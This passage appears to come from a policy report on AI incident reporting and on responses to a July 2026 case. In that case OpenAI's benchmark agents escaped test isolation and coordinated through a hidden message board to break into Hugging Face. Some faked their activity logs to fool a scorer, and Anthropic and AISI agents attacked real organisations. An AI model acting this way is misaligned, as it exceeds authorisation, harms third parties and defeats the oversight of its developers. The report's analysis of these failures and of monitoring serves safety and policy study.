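California would have required the company to report the accident if the server had belonged to a clinic and the overwritten files had led a nurse to give a patient the wrong dose. The accident would then have been a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour could have been the same. Whether an incident must be reported therefore depends partly on luck, which makes California's rule a poor way to find out about dangerous behaviour before it hurts someone.

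None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell the software firm about the break-in, though other laws might. Europe's data protection law, for example, usually gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns that someone has exposed personal data it controls, but the software firm can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

### What news reports miss

Anyone who wanted to count AI accidents before July 2026 had to rely mostly on press reports. The AI Incident Database added 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and autumn 2025, according to Hoffmann. One entry can cover several related events, so this is not a count of separate accidents. The OECD runs a larger monitor that uses AI to classify events in news articles as incidents, which have caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause harm.

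One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat*, illustrates this distinction. Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge built a worm that used language models to adapt its attacks to each target. They tested it only in controlled environments, so the monitor labelled it a hazard. The monitor could include the experiment because the researchers had publicised it.

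A company that has a similar accident in private has no such reason to publicise it. Journalists usually hear about AI failures from customers, victims, court records or people who post screenshots. When an agent misbehaves in a test, the only witnesses may be a few employees with confidentiality agreements. An outside victim may mistake the agent's actions for an ordinary break-in. The company can then fix the fault without any news story appearing.

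News counts of accidents are probably least complete for the most capable models, because companies often use their newest models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Developers also understand their models least during this period.

This matters for a disagreement about whom the law should cover. Hoffmann found that harm was only weakly related to how capable a model was, and criticised policies that use computing power as a stand-in for danger, as the Californian, New York and European rules all do. Her finding is good evidence about harm to the public from AI products, much of which involves simple, specialised systems, but much weaker evidence about accidents inside frontier developers. A database built from news reports would contain few of those accidents even if they were common.

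### Getting companies to report

Medicine and transport have dealt with a similar problem through adverse-event reporting, in which companies, professionals and the public report harm or near misses to a central body. Gailmard and colleagues studied how to adapt this to AI. Whoever designs such a system has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who files it, how soon, who can read it, and what penalties or protections apply.

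They recommend making reports compulsory only for a narrow set of severe events and collecting the rest voluntarily. If a rule is broad or vague, companies may send many useless reports to be safe, or look for reasons not to report at all. A small office could not read everything anyway. The objection is that reporting dangerous behaviour that causes no serious harm would then be voluntary, and companies have the least reason to report when they don't have to.

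By July 2026 California had compulsory incident reporting but little provision for voluntary reporting. It encouraged developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, but had no channel designed for near misses. Federal policy had not filled the gap. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards on incident response and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Gailmard and colleagues considered these proposals a good first step but not a reporting system.

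NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. AI developers had no comparable assurance. California's emergency office can pass incident reports to other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. The European Commission promised not to treat a report as an admission, but act legal doubted whether that promise would hold in practice.

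Confidentiality would also protect a developer less than it protects a pilot. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and publish the rest. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and people in the industry could often guess which one had filed a detailed report.

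## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's accident became public because Hugging Face found intruders in its servers and announced the attack on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents.

### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes a task by using the specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the internet and from the others.

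The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They could all download software from an internal store that had internet access. They used the store to leave each other messages, and then exploited previously unknown flaws to get online through it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

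On 9 July an agent took over a customer's unprotected application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and copied some private data and four private code repositories.

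The break-in served no purpose, even as a way to cheat. The agents had worked out days earlier how to produce the right flag for any task. But the benchmark's published paper describes a second check, on how an agent got its flag, and most of the agents attacked Hugging Face for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were after the test's answers, which is still the usual summary of their motive.

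### Who knew, and when

Agents had started leaving each other notes by 12 May, during training, and some reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responding staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

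On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, which also wiped the messages, then blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders of the response had not understood that the first board existed or why it mattered.

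Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI and tried to analyse it with commercial models, which refused because the requests looked like an attack. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. The company also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

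OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned to the company's internal network, and their activity there set off the alert of 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

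OpenAI said on 21 July that it was involved but explained little. By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more details (Fortune, 2026). The full story took another month to come out.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, operator unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | The steps of the break-in, and the use of accounts on four other services |
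| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The message boards, and the activity since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | The missed warnings, and the number of agents |

### Three investigators, six days

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, carried out the only independent inquiry published that summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

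The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the rest would learn something. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part.

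The investigators also found that about 7 per cent of the agents had faked entries in their own activity records to make it look as if they had run a different command. The fakes they found were small tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers, but the investigators relied on the same records as their main evidence. California's law can require a company to report that an AI deceived its developer, but it is unclear whether fooling a scorer counts.

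#### How it differs from an accident board's inquiry

This investigation was not the kind of independent inquiry into root causes that METR has called for. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, how far the break-in had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate.

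The investigators therefore did not examine the 27 June decision to let the test continue. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission showed in detail how a warning from the Davis-Besse plant had got lost inside a company. The public knows about the warnings at OpenAI mainly from OpenAI's own account. It is fairly candid, but it doesn't explain why the team that saw the message board in May failed to alert the people who needed to know.

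The NTSB can compel testimony, but Wijk and colleagues could only ask OpenAI for data, and they could not run the research model themselves. The NTSB also keeps companies out of its analysis, whereas OpenAI commented on the investigators' draft and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions, including one about how the research model was trained. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions.

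OpenAI did much more than it had to. It planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more records after they pointed out gaps. The investigators published six weeks after the attack ended, much faster than the NTSB usually does. The arrangement worked well for a quick look at how the agents behaved, but it depended throughout on OpenAI's consent, and the company involved in the next incident could refuse.

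### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

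The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' goals. That is hard to accept entirely for Mythos 5, because it had written early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong.

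Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed an accident of its own on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

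These actions took place between 25 and 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's announcement. A public body whose job is to test dangerous models had not yet changed its own practice. It would also be an awkward choice to investigate such accidents, because it has now had one itself.

Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. This supports the suspicion that news reports miss many accidents inside AI developers. Nobody had recorded Anthropic's cases as AI incidents, and they might have stayed unknown if Hugging Face had been less alert.

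### Was it a focusing event?

The incident meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, but some only in part.

The incident was sudden for the public and officials, though OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for two months. It was also the first publicly known attack of its kind. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the British institute had disclosed similar accidents on a smaller scale. If such disclosures become routine, each one will probably get less attention, as road accidents do.

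The attack did little harm. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems, which would be expensive for one firm but far from a disaster. The incident still qualifies as major because the agents reached administrator level at two companies while trying to pass a test, which showed that greater harm was possible.

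The incident mostly harmed Hugging Face, which was well able to speak for itself. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clem Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI could grant both requests without any new law. Delangue at first put pressure on OpenAI rather than on governments, which are the target of the organised victims Birkland describes.

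The incident is the weakest match for the condition that the public and policymakers learn of the event together. The public learned of the attack five days before learning who was responsible, and OpenAI then controlled most of the evidence for five weeks. According to Birkland's account, this should have helped the company contain the issue, but the slow release may also have kept the incident in the news, because each disclosure made it look worse. At the end of August, Basu (2026) still ranked the episode "among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI" in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

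### A warning, an accident or carelessness

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody told them to do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The agents in this incident left thousands of messages where people could later read them and were trying to fool a scoring program. Agents that put the same effort into fooling people would be much harder to catch. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company.

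One reason for doubt is that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal under unusual conditions. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and tools from its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. This is reassuring for customers' use of the models, but less so for internal testing, where developers often remove such protections.

People also use "warning shot" for different dangers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) applied it to the risk that hospitals, banks and utilities will face more capable attacks. A government worried about such attacks would pay for better defences, which would do little to keep a developer's own agents under control.

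Others suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is a fair criticism of its tone, since the statement dwelt on how capable the models were. It is much harder to believe that OpenAI staged the incident, because Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

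An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation describes the incident as a "normal accident", a term the sociologist Charles Perrow used in writing about Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that even flawless management could not prevent every accident, and that society might therefore have to redesign or abandon them. The essay agrees that some accidents are unavoidable but disagrees with Perrow's solution, arguing that an accident can cost less than rebuilding the technology and that people can learn from it, as they did from the Morris worm.

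But the essay appeared on 17 August, nine days before OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings, and OpenAI's management had been far from flawless. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI had let agents share one set of credentials for the software store, and it restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken the store over. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

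In OpenAI's defence, the agents used flaws unknown to the software's maker, and other careful organisations made comparable mistakes that summer. The second point also counts partly against OpenAI, because industry-wide carelessness is a common reason for safety rules. As Hutchins pointed out, criminal law may offer little help because OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone.

Carelessness explains the agents' escape better than their later behaviour. OpenAI could have prevented this attack with ordinary precautions, such as cutting the test machines off from anything connected to the internet. Those precautions would not have changed the models' readiness to join hundreds of other agents in an attack that they described as unauthorised in their own reasoning. OpenAI is still trying to train this readiness out of them.

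## What governments and companies did from July to December 2026

By early December 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face had led to inquiries and hearings in Congress, a lawsuit against OpenAI and a voluntary agreement at the White House, but Congress had not passed a law in response. Other events also alarmed politicians that autumn, including a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, so the break-in did not cause everything that followed.

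### August: a letter and a secret framework

On 3 August, a House committee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). OpenAI had admitted 13 days earlier that the agents were its own. The request was a modest first step, because companies usually give such briefings in private and not under oath.

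The next day, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

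The break-in was probably not the only reason for the framework, although the date makes it look like a quick reaction. Officials came to the meeting with a draft, and both sides also wanted to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. Forlini describes the framework as a way to vet models before their release. If it covers nothing else, it would not have applied to the research model that most of the July agents ran on, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

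### September: a second cause for alarm

On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the warnings its staff had missed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was, in his view, more than 10 per cent.

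Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, made his investigation of OpenAI public on 10 September. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he opened the inquiry because of what OpenAI had disclosed in August, and that he called the company's failure to take stronger action during the test "reckless". His letter to Altman also quoted the researchers' predictions of human extinction. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, describes him as using them to strengthen his case.

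Hawley asked 16 questions and demanded internal documents by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that METR and Redwood Research had seen too little of what led to the attack. A Senate committee could fill those gaps by subpoenaing records that outside researchers can only ask for, but Hawley began with a request.

On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

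On 16 September, 20 advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. AI safety now has an organised community like the one that pressed for prevention after earthquakes, and it extends beyond researchers.

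A week later Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI and create a federal department for the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He had announced the bill in the week of Coxon's resignation.

Companies kept disclosing accidents. Meta reported one in August, and by 10 September Anthropic had raised its count of real-world break-ins from three to four. Later that month Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. These later reports helped keep the original incident in the news.

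### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

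1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
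4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and none of the commitments has a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. But the accord mostly describes what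 companies "should" do, which would make a broken promise hard to prove.

Parts of the accord fit what went wrong in July. The first layer deals directly with models that break into other people's systems. The second might also have helped, because a team responsible for checking safeguards could have objected to the unused monitors and the quick restart of the tests. The accord does better than many laws by Birkland's standard, which is whether a policy reflects the causes of the disaster.

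The accord is much weaker on enforcement. The committee of independent directors resembles the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley required after Enron, but Sarbanes-Oxley also created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, had peer pressure among utilities and a federal regulator that could close a plant, but no agency has comparable power over a company that ignores its AI auditor.

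The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation and as Washington's response to the recent series of safety failures.

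Trump also signed an executive order that day which, unlike the accord, was binding. It directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### A lawsuit and a Senate hearing

On the day of the accord, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a campaign group, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated the state's law on computer access. LASST is seeking an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

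An injunction would bind OpenAI in a way the accord does not, because courts can punish disobedience as contempt. LASST faces two difficulties in winning one. It was not the victim of the break-in, so it may have to show that it has a right to sue. Laws on computer access also usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, titled "Rogue AI", the next day. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued for making developers liable for the damage their systems do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law. He told Tech Policy Press, a news site, that a clearer law would still be better than many confusing court decisions. He suggested strict liability,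 which makes a developer pay even if it was careful, for cases where an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

The July incident caused no injury, and a website for AI models probably does not count as critical infrastructure. Ohm's version of strict liability might therefore not have covered the incident the hearing was about. California's reporting law has a similar gap.

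The senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, found it implausible that a government that restricts the internet as heavily as China's does would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

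Witnesses also raised problems at the hearing that had little to do with escaped test agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, warned about automated AI research and models that knowingly deceive people. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described how an attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

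Gaudette asked Congress to give the operators of such systems a clearer federal contact during an attack. DARPA gave CERT/CC a similar job in 1988. Such a contact would also help against human attackers, but it would not stop a developer from losing control of its agents. Liability might give developers a reason to be careful, but it would not help a utility during an attack. Holding a hearing is easier than passing a law, partly because a hearing can cover both ideas without anyone having to choose between them.

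### A task force without powers

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They are to coordinate federal policy to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to deal with groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

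The force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its announced tasks do not include investigating accidents. Its legal basis is weaker than that of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which at least was based on an executive order, and it lacks all four of the features that Lewis linked to longer survival. It could still have influence while it exists, because its members already have power in their other jobs.

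Ferguson has the most relevant power. Before joining the force, he opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from tests. In early October, Stan expected formal demands for information within weeks. The FTC can go to court to enforce such demands, so it could obtain records that OpenAI did not give METR.

Ferguson's role is awkward because he is supposed to coordinate with companies that he is also investigating, and he was in the room when they signed the accord. Including METR in the investigation is also awkward, because METR helped produce that summer's only independent account of the July break-in. The FTC may have good reasons for questioning METR, but if outside researchers come to expect a federal investigation after examining a company's accident, fewer of them may volunteer to examine the next one.

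### The election, a caucus and another hearing

AI featured in November's midterm elections, and some of the backlash against it was about data centres. On 19 November, 26 members of the House founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but cannot pass them or compel anyone to testify. In their announcement, they cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's similar cases as evidence that Congress needed to understand the risks better. The caucus plans to respond to incidents by bringing developers, independent experts and officials together to brief legislators.

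Seven of the AI safety caucus's founders were Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI. Members of both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and others proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents.

On 2 December, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the agents' break-ins. Democrats, who take control of the House in January, promised investigations and new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies could not call their models too strong to control if they left gaps in their own systems.

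Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fell short, and worried that a rule that took two or three years to write would be out of date by the time it was finished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours light regulation, agreed that agencies should use the laws they have. He attributed the July incident to decisions by the people who designed the test environment, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and said courts could require them to take reasonable care.

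This is a stronger argument than the usual complaint that regulation slows innovation, and it fits OpenAI's own account of its mistakes. It works better for lawsuits over damage than for prevention, because a court normally hears about an accident only after someone has noticed it, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, had already warned in September that many incidents might never become public. The federal law against hacking also requires intent, so Hawley has suggested amending it to let prosecutors charge developers for their agents' break-ins.

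### What the companies changed

Companies could change their practices faster than Congress could act. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July while it searched its records. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and, according to Solender and Curi, slowed the release of a model because of the breach. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

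The agents in July had also gone beyond an authorised task, so the shelving suggests that OpenAI had begun to treat such behaviour as a reason not to release a model. The delay was short, however, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

By then, OpenAI was under pressure from more than the incident. On the day Altman announced the postponement, the New York Times reported that people inside the company had warned about safety months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. Investors were also watching OpenAI, which, Basu notes, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. Competition gives a company a reason to reverse changes like these, and it can do so without telling anyone.

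The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, is the closest thing to a standing body through which developers share reports. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and does not require them to tell victims or the public.

The summer's events give some reason to doubt that it works for accidents inside a developer. A team at OpenAI knew by late May that agents in training had reached the internet, but Anthropic did not start searching its own records until OpenAI's public announcement in July. An early warning could have prompted that search two months sooner. The nuclear industry addressed the same problem through INPO's system for screening fault reports. The accord's regular meetings could grow into something similar, but so far the companies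 have promised only to discuss standards.

### Reports to regulators, and action abroad

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported the break-in to California, because the state keeps incident reports confidential. OpenAI may not have had to report it, because nobody was hurt.

Europe took two official steps around the time of the incident, but neither was a response to it. The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in May, two months before the break-in. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, a date the AI Act had set in 2024. That power may affect how the Commission handles the next incident.

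Britain's AI Security Institute explained an accident in its own tests during the summer. In September, technology executives called for action at the United Nations on the same day Sanders unveiled his bill. Their appeal shows only that companies were asking for an international response. Even after Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree on two conventions.

### Which of these did the incident cause?

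The House committee wrote to Altman five weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't explain that letter. Congress did little visible work between the letter and 8 September, but the three weeks after the resignation brought two Senate inquiries, a hearing and a major bill. Based on the dates alone, Coxon's resignation might seem to have mattered more than the agent incidents.

Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Congress is normally in recess for most of August, and OpenAI did not disclose its missed warnings until August 26, so legislators came back to both stories at about the same time. Counting letters and hearings can't separate the effects of two events less than two weeks apart.

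Former insiders have also testified to Congress without an accident prompting the hearing. In September 2024, former OpenAI staff and board members warned a Senate subcommittee about the company's approach to safety, and no law followed. Hawley was the senior Republican at that hearing too. The 2026 hearing is therefore weak evidence by itself that the break-in changed what Congress was willing to do.

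The break-in seems to have changed what people in Congress talk about. In 2026 they had logs, a victim and a sequence of decisions to ask about, and most of the proposals since then deal with testing, unauthorised access or incident reports. This fits Kingdon's view that a disaster has the most effect when it confirms an existing worry. The resignations probably made the danger feel urgent, and the incident gave people a specific example of it.

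| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Link to the July incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework for reviewing models | 4 August | Voluntary and secret | Unclear |
| Changes to companies' tests and releases | From July | Voluntary | Strong at first, then mixed with other pressures |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary, no penalties | Moderate, through its commitment on hacking |
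| Order on the term "super intelligence" | 29 September | Binding on federal agencies | None apparent |
| LASST's lawsuit | 29 September | Binding on OpenAI only if the court grants an injunction | Direct |
| FTC investigation | Open by early October | Can lead to enforceable demands | Strong, though it covers other escapes too |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | No powers of its own | Weak |
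| House caucus | 19 November | None | Moderate, since its founders cited the breach |
| Sanders's bill, the SAFE AI Act and a review board | September to November | Proposed only | Moderate, alongside other causes |

### Attention in December

By December, attention in Congress had clearly not fallen back to its earlier level. A House committee held a hearing on the agents' break-ins more than four months after OpenAI's first announcement, and by then legislators had stopped treating them as one company's mishap. New disclosures helped sustain their attention, much as WorldCom's fraud had kept up the pressure for Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron. But the later AI incidents were smaller than the first, and people may get used to them.

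Public opinion is harder to judge. The caucus cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it. These legislators have a reason to stress public concern, and figures from a single moment can't show whether concern rose after July. Voters may also have been thinking about data centres or jobs. The 43 per cent figure is perhaps more useful, because it means both parties still have something to gain by taking up the issue.

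In Downs's terms, the United States was probably late in the second stage, when people are alarmed and fairly confident that somebody can fix the problem, and entering the third, when they see what sacrifices a fix would require. The senators' argument about China was about those sacrifices, and the White House had already chosen the least demanding remedy proposed. Forgetting, as defined here, takes about two years, so nobody can say before the summer of 2028 whether it has happened.

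From January, the new House majority can sustain attention by holding hearings and issuing subpoenas without anyone else's consent. To become law, however, a bill still needs to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

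## How other kinds of AI incident were handled, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI did not need permission to run the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in, so no agency could withdraw it afterwards. Four months later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction zone six days earlier, though nobody was hurt. Responders to other kinds of AI incident ranged from the FBI to a software company's customer service.

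### Driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each new label erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. They had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and relied on a human operator, who was looking at her phone.

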